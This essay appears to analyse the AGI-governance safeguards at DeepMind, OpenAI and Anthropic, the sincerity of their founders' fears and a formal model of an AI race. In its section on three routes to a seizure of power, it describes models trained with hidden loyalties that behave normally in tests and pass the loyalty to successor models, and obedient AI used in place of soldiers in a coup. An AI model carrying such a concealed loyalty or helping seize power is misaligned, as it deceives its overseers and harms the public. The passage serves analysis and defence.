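DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted rules meant to stop one party from controlling AGI. DeepMind's founders wanted to restrain Google, which was buying their company. OpenAI's founders wanted to restrain investors and one another, and Anthropic's wanted to restrain shareholders. Some of these rules were strict, but the party they were supposed to restrain could often cancel them.

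### DeepMind's terms with Google

DeepMind's founders set two main conditions when they sold the company to Google in 2014: a ban on military use, and an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not taken part in the negotiations but believed that DeepMind turned down a better financial offer partly because Google promised the board.

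The public learned about the board from a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the members or say what they discussed. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but had mostly been educating its members. If he meant the council that included Musk and met once, at SpaceX, he overstated its progress. Bostrom defended the slow start, saying that the board was supposed to deal with long-term issues and that doing this well mattered more than doing it quickly. But a secret board could not reassure anyone who feared Google or Hassabis, because outsiders could not tell whether it had any power.

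DeepMind's Ethics Board may have had a great deal of power on paper. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to an unnamed person familiar with the deal, the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Under those terms, Google would own the company but could not take control of that technology on its own. Another unnamed source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

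Such an agreement would have dealt with Musk's fear of Larry Page much better than with his fear of Hassabis, who would have had a seat on the panel alongside his two co-founders. Hodson doesn't say how many other members there were, or who would decide that a program counted as AGI. The definition could matter as much as the votes, because a company that releases a slightly better system every few months might never announce that it has reached AGI, and the board's special powers would then never take effect.

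Google also funded DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. The division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, had written in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. A member of the independent panel reviewing the division had already resigned, reportedly because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, though its chairman disagreed. The health division was a minor part of DeepMind, but its absorption showed that Google could reorganise part of the company quickly.

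DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported that Google had ended the talks. The founders had suggested a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after it had invested so much money, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind's losses had reached £477 million in 2019. Google chose a review council made up mostly of its own senior executives to oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy.

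If the earlier agreement had put AGI beyond Google's control, the founders would have had much less reason to ask for non-profit status. Either the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed, or the founders doubted they could enforce it. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and now employed the founders, so it is hard to see who would have taken it to court.

### The end of the ban on military use

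In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed that wording in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". This is close to the argument that democracies need to stay ahead of China. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* concluded that the pledge he had extracted from Google in 2014 "is no more".

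In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider.

Turner, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on such a contract. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, because he thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for the company. Turner believes Dean never made the threat. Turner himself resigned in June, so he is not a neutral source, but Nolan's report supports his account of the contract's main term.

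Turner also quotes Hassabis telling his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that wouldn't depend on anybody's goodwill. Hassabis later decided to build real trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue arose. That may have been his best remaining option after 2021. But his influence then depended on his job, and in August 2026 he gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, while Google said it would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

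DeepMind still has review bodies. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council that checks projects against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg. These bodies may well improve DeepMind's decisions, but Google can rewrite the principles they apply, as it did in 2025.

### OpenAI's Charter and its profit cap

OpenAI already had the non-profit control that Google refused DeepMind. Altman also planned a bylaw on dangerous technology, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but it would have required the board's consent only to release such technology, so OpenAI could have kept a dangerous system for its own use without breaking the bylaw.

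In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The promise covers OpenAI's internal use of its systems as well as customers' use after release. But the Charter does not define "unduly" or name an outsider to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

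The Charter also contains the stop-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

OpenAI wrote this clause because it feared a late race in which nobody has time for safety precautions. It has never announced that it was invoking the clause. Axios reported that in August 2026 Hassabis told his staff he felt AGI was "close at hand", but OpenAI did not offer to help DeepMind. OpenAI could easily defend that decision. Suppose it thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and gives itself the same chance. The rival has passed the suggested threshold but is not ahead, so OpenAI can keep competing.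 The clause is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, when it would be most useful. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival shared its values, although several of its main rivals exist because their founders fell out with its leaders.

Even if the clause worked perfectly, it would concentrate power, because the leading lab would gain OpenAI's researchers and computers and lose a competitor that might have kept it in check.

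OpenAI capped investors' returns in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. The caps were supposed to stop a few investors from collecting most of the wealth that AGI might create. They did not affect who controlled the company, and they would make no difference unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

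### What survived the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company, and only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake. That control proved weak in practice in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and the staff forced his return.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charitable assets, could influence the outcome. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed the restructuring in October. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, the same type of company that Musk's aide had registered in 2017. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over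 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%.

The restructuring abolished the profit cap. The effect on the Foundation depends on how much money AGI makes. Suppose the investors' capped claims had totaled $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received only what was left above them, and the Foundation keeps its 26% but gains no extra shares.

| Total paid out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
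|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary, very successful company, but much worse off if its profits are extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for.

Other protections survived or became firmer. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI made these commitments to the two attorneys general, who can act if it breaks them. Musk's lawsuit threatened the restructuring but failed in 2026, leaving these terms in place.

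The weak point is the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company it supervises. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The agreement with Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, which is better but still leaves most of the directors on both boards.

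OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained another safeguard. Microsoft's licence originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. This let Microsoft pay for much of the research without gaining control of AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had built AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived first. The change makes it harder for OpenAI to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI early. At least two companies could also use an AGI that OpenAI built before 2032, which limits OpenAI's monopoly but falls short of the broad access its founders promised.

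By late 2026, the OpenAI safeguards with the clearest legal force were the Foundation's right to choose directors and the safety committee's power to block a release. The Charter's promises are much harder to enforce because they are vague and OpenAI interprets them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. This form allows directors to balance profit against a public purpose, but shareholders normally still elect them. In September 2023 Anthropic said it had created a special class of shares, with voting rights but no claim on profits, and given them to a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. At first they could elect one of the company's five directors, and the number would rise in stages to a majority. They can also remove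 the directors they elect.

The Trust is meant to stop investors from forcing the company to put profit ahead of safety. It could also restrain the founders, since a board majority can dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees do not run the company and cannot veto a particular model or contract. They have to choose directors who will act, and those directors have to learn of a problem in time.

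Shareholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the details needed to judge how easily shareholders could do this. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic had called the Trust an experiment and described the supermajority rule as a failsafe in case the design went wrong. It also said the required supermajority would grow with the Trust's power.

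Having some override is reasonable, because five trustees whom nobody could correct would be a small unelected group with a great deal of power over AGI, much like the five governors Altman proposed in 2015. But the size of the supermajority, and how many votes the founders and the largest investors have, determine whether the override is an emergency measure or an easy way to overrule the trustees. Publishing both figures would have answered most of the criticism.

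The Trust was also slow to use its power. Two of the five original trustees left within about seven months, and for more than a year only three remained. The Trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. Anthropic had expected the Trust to be able to elect a majority of the board by late 2024, but the Trust's choices became a majority only in 2026, on a larger board. So far the Trust has not publicly opposed Anthropic's management. It could agree with management, settle disagreements in private, or be weak. Outsiders can't tell which, and OpenAI's board also looked powerful until it tried to use its power.

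### Three routes to a seizure of power

The labs designed most of these safeguards with investors and owners in mind. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. They might be the leaders of an AI company, military officers, or a head of state who wants to escape the limits of the office.

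One route to a coup, which Amodei also described, is to use obedient AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. The plotters would not need to replace a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

Another route is to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Someone with access to training could make a model behave normally in tests but secretly serve that person. An army or government might then install it without knowing this. If the model helps to develop later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

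The plotters might also have exclusive access to the best systems. A lab could have an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and could run a very large number of copies of it. If a few executives can use those copies without anyone watching, they have the equivalent of a large expert staff that the rest of the world doesn't know about.

The table sets the labs' safeguards against these three routes.

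| Safeguard | Who could override it | Position in late 2026 | Route it might block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ban on military use | Google | Gone | Replacing soldiers and officials |
| DeepMind's Ethics Board | Google, in practice | No sign that it controls AGI | Exclusive access |
| OpenAI's non-profit control | Staff and investors, in practice | In force, with overlapping boards | Exclusive access, if directors know about it |
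| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | In force | None directly, since it mainly controls releases |
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | OpenAI | Never invoked | None; it could strengthen the leader's exclusive access |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and its investors | Gone | None |
| Anthropic's Trust | A supermajority of shareholders | In force, untested | Exclusive access, if directors know about it |

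Of these safeguards, only DeepMind's ban on military use directly addressed the first route. The contract that followed the ban allows any lawful use, which is little protection against a head of state who controls the officials interpreting the law. Anthropic insisted on limits in its own dealings with the Pentagon, and the government punished it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If the training works, this would restore some of the protection that soldiers used to provide by disobeying orders. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the models, so it can change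 both. It also says that some of its specialised models do not fully follow the constitution, and these might include the models that matter most in a coup.

Boards also depend on people to carry out their decisions. When directors dismiss a chief executive, somebody has to change the passwords and stop following his instructions. In 2023, OpenAI's employees refused to accept the board's dismissal of its chief executive and threatened to leave. Turner hoped that Dean could stop the Pentagon contract with the same threat. Such threats will lose their force if AI systems take over the research. A board might then have the legal right to dismiss an executive while all the AI systems still followed his instructions.

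None of the safeguards in the table is designed to find hidden loyalties, which would never be put to directors for a vote. The report's remedies are mostly technical. Outside experts could inspect models and their training data, and labs could keep records that no one person can alter and require several people to approve any change to how a model is trained. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's directors could demand such measures, but they would still rely partly on staff to tell them the truth.

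The non-profit's board and the Trust could both address exclusive access, for example by requiring logs of how executives use the most capable models. Controls on release help less and can make the problem worse. If a safety committee holds back a dangerous model for six months while staff continue to use it, the lab has exclusive access for that time. The report suggests giving access to the same capabilities, at least for defence, to trusted outsiders such as other parts of government and independent evaluators. A lab could then delay public release without remaining the only party that knows what the model can do.

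## Was the fear a real motive or a justification?

Most of the labs' safeguards against control by one party turned out to be weak. That alone does not show that the founders never took the danger seriously, because sincere people also write bad rules, so answering the question takes other evidence.

A fear is a motive if it changes what a person does. It is a justification if the person would have done the same thing anyway and mentions the fear because it sounds better than ambition or greed.

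### How to infer a motive

A founder's private statements from before any quarrel are better evidence of his motives than his statements in court, because he wasn't yet building a case. The recipient also matters, since a private email can be a sales pitch.

A founder's sacrifices are usually better evidence of sincerity than his statements. For example, say there is a 50% chance that a founder is sincere about the fear. If sincere founders mention it to recruits 90% of the time, and insincere ones do so 60% of the time because it attracts idealists, hearing a founder mention it raises the probability of sincerity only to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If 30% of sincere founders would turn down a better offer because of the fear, and only 3% of insincere ones would turn one down for other reasons, seeing a founder do so raises the probability from 50% to about 91% (0.30 ÷ 0.33).

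Another test is whether he applied the principle to himself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes a country that races because winning is in its interest from one that claims it morally ought to race. The moral claim assumes that the country's victory would be much better for the world. The labs' founders mostly made the moral claim, so they owed other people a reason to trust them. Accepting limits on their own power would have been a good one.

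Finally, to count as a real motive, the fear has to explain behavior that other motives don't. A founder who wanted money would have sought equity, and one driven by scientific ambition would have gone wherever computing power was available. If the fear was mainly a recruiting tool, it should be prominent in announcements and rare in private messages. If it was a way to get state funding, founders should have mentioned a foreign enemy whenever they spoke to officials.

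### The limits of the emails

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's founders became public because Musk sued. His side filed the messages that helped him, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. Neither side had a reason to publish everything, and the founders also made many decisions in meetings and phone calls.

Musk and OpenAI disagreed about most things, but both benefited from saying they had been afraid of Google in 2015. So neither had much reason to look for emails suggesting that the fear was exaggerated.

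The record also makes comparisons between people unfair. Brockman may look greedier than the others partly because he wrote more down. Musk's lawyers obtained his private notes about money, so the public can read them. Nobody has obtained a diary by Hassabis, and much of what is known about his motives comes from his biographer's interviews with him.

### What Musk v. Altman settled

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. By the time of the trial, he was accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether the later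 restructuring breached it.

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the trust claim go to trial, although she wrote that the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She split the trial into liability and remedies phases and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

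Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no "smoking-gun document", and the judge said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge immediately adopted their finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

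Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports the resulting cut-off dates, counted back from August 2024, as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports trial evidence that his doubts began earlier.

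OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict a substantive decision and said Musk had been saving his claims to use against a competitor. The timing is consistent with Savitt's claim, since Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued the next year. But the jury decided only that Musk sued too late, not why he waited. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) stress that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The jurors also did not say whose account of 2015 or 2017 they believed.

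A ruling on the merits would not have settled whether the fear was a real motive, because the court had to determine what the founders promised Musk and whether they kept the promise. Someone can sincerely fear an AGI dictatorship and still break a promise to a donor. The judge had also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the court would not have decided whether the founders' fears were reasonable.

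Musk's lawyers said on the day of the verdict that they intended to appeal, and he named the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. If he won the appeal, he would probably have to return to the trial court before anyone ruled on his main claims.

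Some headlines have confused this case with two others, neither of which is about why anyone founded OpenAI. xAI's Ninth Circuit appeal is about trade secrets that OpenAI allegedly obtained by hiring xAI's staff. In Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of an anticompetitive arrangement with Apple, and a jury trial is due to start on 15 March 2027.

### Did the founders accept limits on themselves?

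| Founder | Limit he wanted on others | Limit he accepted or proposed for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Larry Page should not control the future of AI | His majority at OpenAI would shrink, with no binding deadline |
| Altman | Google should not be first, and no one person should control AGI | A board that could dismiss him; after it did, most of its members left |
| Brockman | No one person should have absolute control | The same rule, though he had no prospect of absolute control |
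| Sutskever | The same, and later a cap on the strongest superintelligence | The cap would bind his own company if it led |
| Hassabis | Google should not use DeepMind's work for war or control its AGI alone | A board on which he and his two co-founders reportedly sat |

None of them did very well on this test. Brockman and Sutskever asked for a rule that would not have required them to give anything up, and Sutskever has not explained how anyone would enforce his cap. Altman accepted the strongest limit, but it failed the only time it was used.

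### Musk

Musk tried to keep DeepMind away from Google in 2013, when he had no AI lab of his own to promote. In 2016 he told Altman and Brockman privately that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress. He was the funder, so he had no need to impress them.

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, some of it after he had left the board. He received no shares, because OpenAI was a non-profit. Someone who only wanted to make money from AI would have invested the money instead, though the sum was affordable for a billionaire and far less than he had promised to cover.

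The evidence that Musk's fear was not his real motive is mostly about his wish for control. WIRED reports that he agreed to the creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm but decided not to invest in it after losing his bid to control it. If his overriding concern had been to keep AGI away from Google, he should have wanted OpenAI, as Google's strongest independent opponent, to have the money whoever ran it. But he may have thought the money would be wasted, since he wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change.

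A wish for control would also explain Musk's offer for DeepMind, his plan to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and his founding of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. It doesn't explain as well the years he spent donating to OpenAI, which he didn't own. He probably feared Google controlling superintelligence but didn't object to controlling it himself, which would mean he feared particular people more than concentrated power.

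Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is weak evidence on whether his fear was sincere. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He would not have kept the money, which counts in his favour. But he asked for this only in April 2026, weeks before the trial, and a win could have crippled his main competitor.

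### Altman

Altman's first email about Google, in May 2015, is some evidence that the fear was a real motive, because it was private and came well before any dispute. But he was pitching Elon Musk, who was rich and already afraid of Google, so the email is weaker evidence than it would be if Altman had wanted nothing from him.

Two books published in 2025 present Altman differently. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the large AI companies to colonial empires. It treats OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity as a justification for taking data, labour and resources, much as empires once claimed to be civilising people. Keach Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, portrays him as a skilled dealmaker with a long-standing faith in technological progress. Altman cooperated with Hagey but not with Hao, so Hagey had better access to his account of his motives, while Hao depended less on his goodwill.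 If Hagey is right, Altman might well have wanted to start an AI lab even if Google had not existed.

Sam Altman took no direct stake in OpenAI for years, which is hard to explain if he wanted money. A desire for influence would explain it better, since he ended up running a company that investors valued at $852 billion.

The best evidence against Altman's sincerity is that he named a different threat to each audience. He named Google to Musk, a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to American intelligence officials in 2017, and Musk to the jury in 2026. Sincere people also choose examples that their listeners care about, and all three might be dangerous. But he wanted money from the officials and never produced his evidence for the Chinese project, so at least in that case the fear looks more like a justification than a motive.

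### Brockman and Sutskever

Brockman and Sutskever objected to one-man control while negotiating over their own shares, so they had a personal interest in the objections they raised in their 2017 email. But sending it put most of their funding at risk, and they lost Musk. Founders who cared only about their stakes might also have rejected Musk's terms, but they would have had no reason to demand a guarantee about who would control AGI years later.

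Brockman's later behaviour is harder to connect with that demand. In August 2025 he and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Brockman could sincerely believe that a Chinese victory is the greater danger. But he has a stake in OpenAI, so he would gain from light regulation even if he did not fear China.

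The evidence that the fear was a real motive is stronger for Sutskever. He talked to a film-maker about permanent dictatorships while he was at OpenAI, and in 2023 he turned against Altman, an ally whose company was making him rich. A personal grievance could also explain why he turned on Altman, and he publicly regretted doing so within days. He now runs a competing lab, which is consistent with ambition. Still, he is the only one of the four who acted on the fear against his own side when he had a lot to lose.

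### DeepMind's founders

Fear of a rival explains little about DeepMind's founding in 2010, when there were hardly any rivals and Hassabis's stated aim was scientific. The fear is easier to see in the terms of the company's 2014 sale.

DeepMind was secretive about its ethics board for a long time, which suggests that the founders wanted the board for its own sake, since a company that sets one up for publicity tells people about it. The founders also turned down more money from Facebook, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hassabis had other reasons to prefer Google.

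The founders then spent years asking Google for more independence, which most founders who sell a company would want, whatever they think about AGI. Scientific ambition would also explain why Hassabis stayed at Google after the talks failed and after Google dropped its ban on weapons work. He says he stayed to influence decisions about safety, which may also be true, but ambition would probably have kept him there without the fear.

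### The rhetoric of a race with China

Scholars have studied the fear of China more than the fear of Google, because companies and politicians express the fear of China in public. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the rhetoric soon after China published its national AI plan. They considered the dangers of talking about a race separately from the dangers of an actual one. They also thought the talk reflected real changes, including competition among companies for a small pool of researchers and China's ambitious goals. OpenAI's emails about counteroffers, still private at the time, support their point about competition for researchers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise said that a race already existed in practice.

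Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many who promote the story of a race with China benefit from it through investments and looser rules.

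One way to test whether the fear was a real motive is to look at what people ask for when they mention China. Someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence should ask for things that would hinder one, such as better security or controls on chips. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. Relaxing them might help American labs compete, but OpenAI would want this even if China had no AI industry. Zuckerberg had already warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when discussing rules on technology such as facial recognition, which has little to do with superintelligence.

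Politicians also use the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies cite national security to argue against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America will beat China by innovating, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, both believers and opportunists will use the word, so counting mentions won't distinguish them.

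Private statements are more useful evidence of motive. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials brought every background conversation back to China and were unusually blunt about wanting to beat it to advanced AI. These officials had no shares to promote, though they did have a policy to defend. They seem to have believed the story, even if it was wrong, as Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks. Transformer's article, which he helped to research, acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

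This research can't show whether Musk was really afraid of Google in 2015, because it is about a different rival and mostly about what companies gain from the fear. A lobbyist's use of the argument in 2025 doesn't rule out that a founder sincerely believed it ten years earlier.

### Mixed and changing motives

The fear was probably both a real motive and a justification. Grba (2026) argues that speculation about superintelligence influences research and industry practice and also feeds corporate rhetoric. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on winning the race to superintelligence, and soon afterwards he started a hedge fund. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it invested in energy, chips and data centres. These investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but he also gains when he persuades governments to build what he recommends.

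It makes more sense to ask which decisions would have been different without the fear. Musk would hardly have insisted on a billion-dollar pledge if he had not feared Google. OpenAI would probably have become a for-profit company anyway, because its founders needed more money for computers than donors would give.

The incentives also changed. In 2015 nobody at OpenAI could expect to get rich from owning part of it, since it had no shares. WIRED reports that Musk and Altman thought a non-profit would give them the "moral high ground" over Google, so the principle was already useful to them. Brockman and Sutskever lost their biggest donor when they objected in 2017 to one person controlling AGI. The principle was far more useful by 2026, when Altman made the same objection in court while defending one of the most valuable companies in the world.

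## Did the fear produce the race it was meant to prevent?

In 2015 OpenAI's founders thought Google was on its way to AGI almost unopposed. By 2026 Google was competing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese labs, and the heads of some of these companies were asking for help to slow down. Elon Musk now says that his attempt to counter Google made AI develop faster. But cheaper computers and ordinary commercial rivalry might have had the same result without him.

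### A model of the race

Before OpenAI existed, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how hostility between competitors could make them careless. In the model, each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

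Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who expects the rival to become a permanent dictator.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, so racing is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stands aside as long as

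s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, or at complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. The follower would race, because that is better than the 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) it would get from the leader's victory. If the leader dropped to 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it would already get 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) by standing aside. The leader therefore stays at 0.6, with a 40% chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

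| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | None |
| 0.3 | 67% | None | None |

With a lead of 0.3, there is no danger if the follower's enmity is 0.3 or less. The leader wins in every cell of the table, so the follower's enmity affects how dangerous the AI is but not who builds it. The leader's own enmity is not part of the calculation. The leader cuts its precautions because of what the follower might do.

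Adding teams raises the risk in this version of the model, because the second-best team is then usually closer to the best one. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk. Two completely hostile teams that knew nobody's capability, including their own, would face a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%. They suggested that teams build trust and, where possible, merge.

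These percentages are illustrations and do not estimate the danger from any real lab. The model assumes that every team has the same enmity and judges the risks correctly, that governments play no part, and that the first AI decides everything. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work also makes a product better. The number of teams is fixed, so the model can't be used to test whether fear leads people to start new ones. Enmity is also taken as given, though accepting some risk of disaster to stop a rival might be reasonable if he really would rule as a tyrant forever.

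### How fear of Google became a need for billions

OpenAI started out behind Google, and its founders wanted to spend more as their fear of a Google victory grew. In June 2017, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Ilya Sutskever explained to Musk and Greg Brockman why small labs could no longer keep up. Until recently, Google could use a large cluster of computers to run more experiments than a university, but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to be competitive. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

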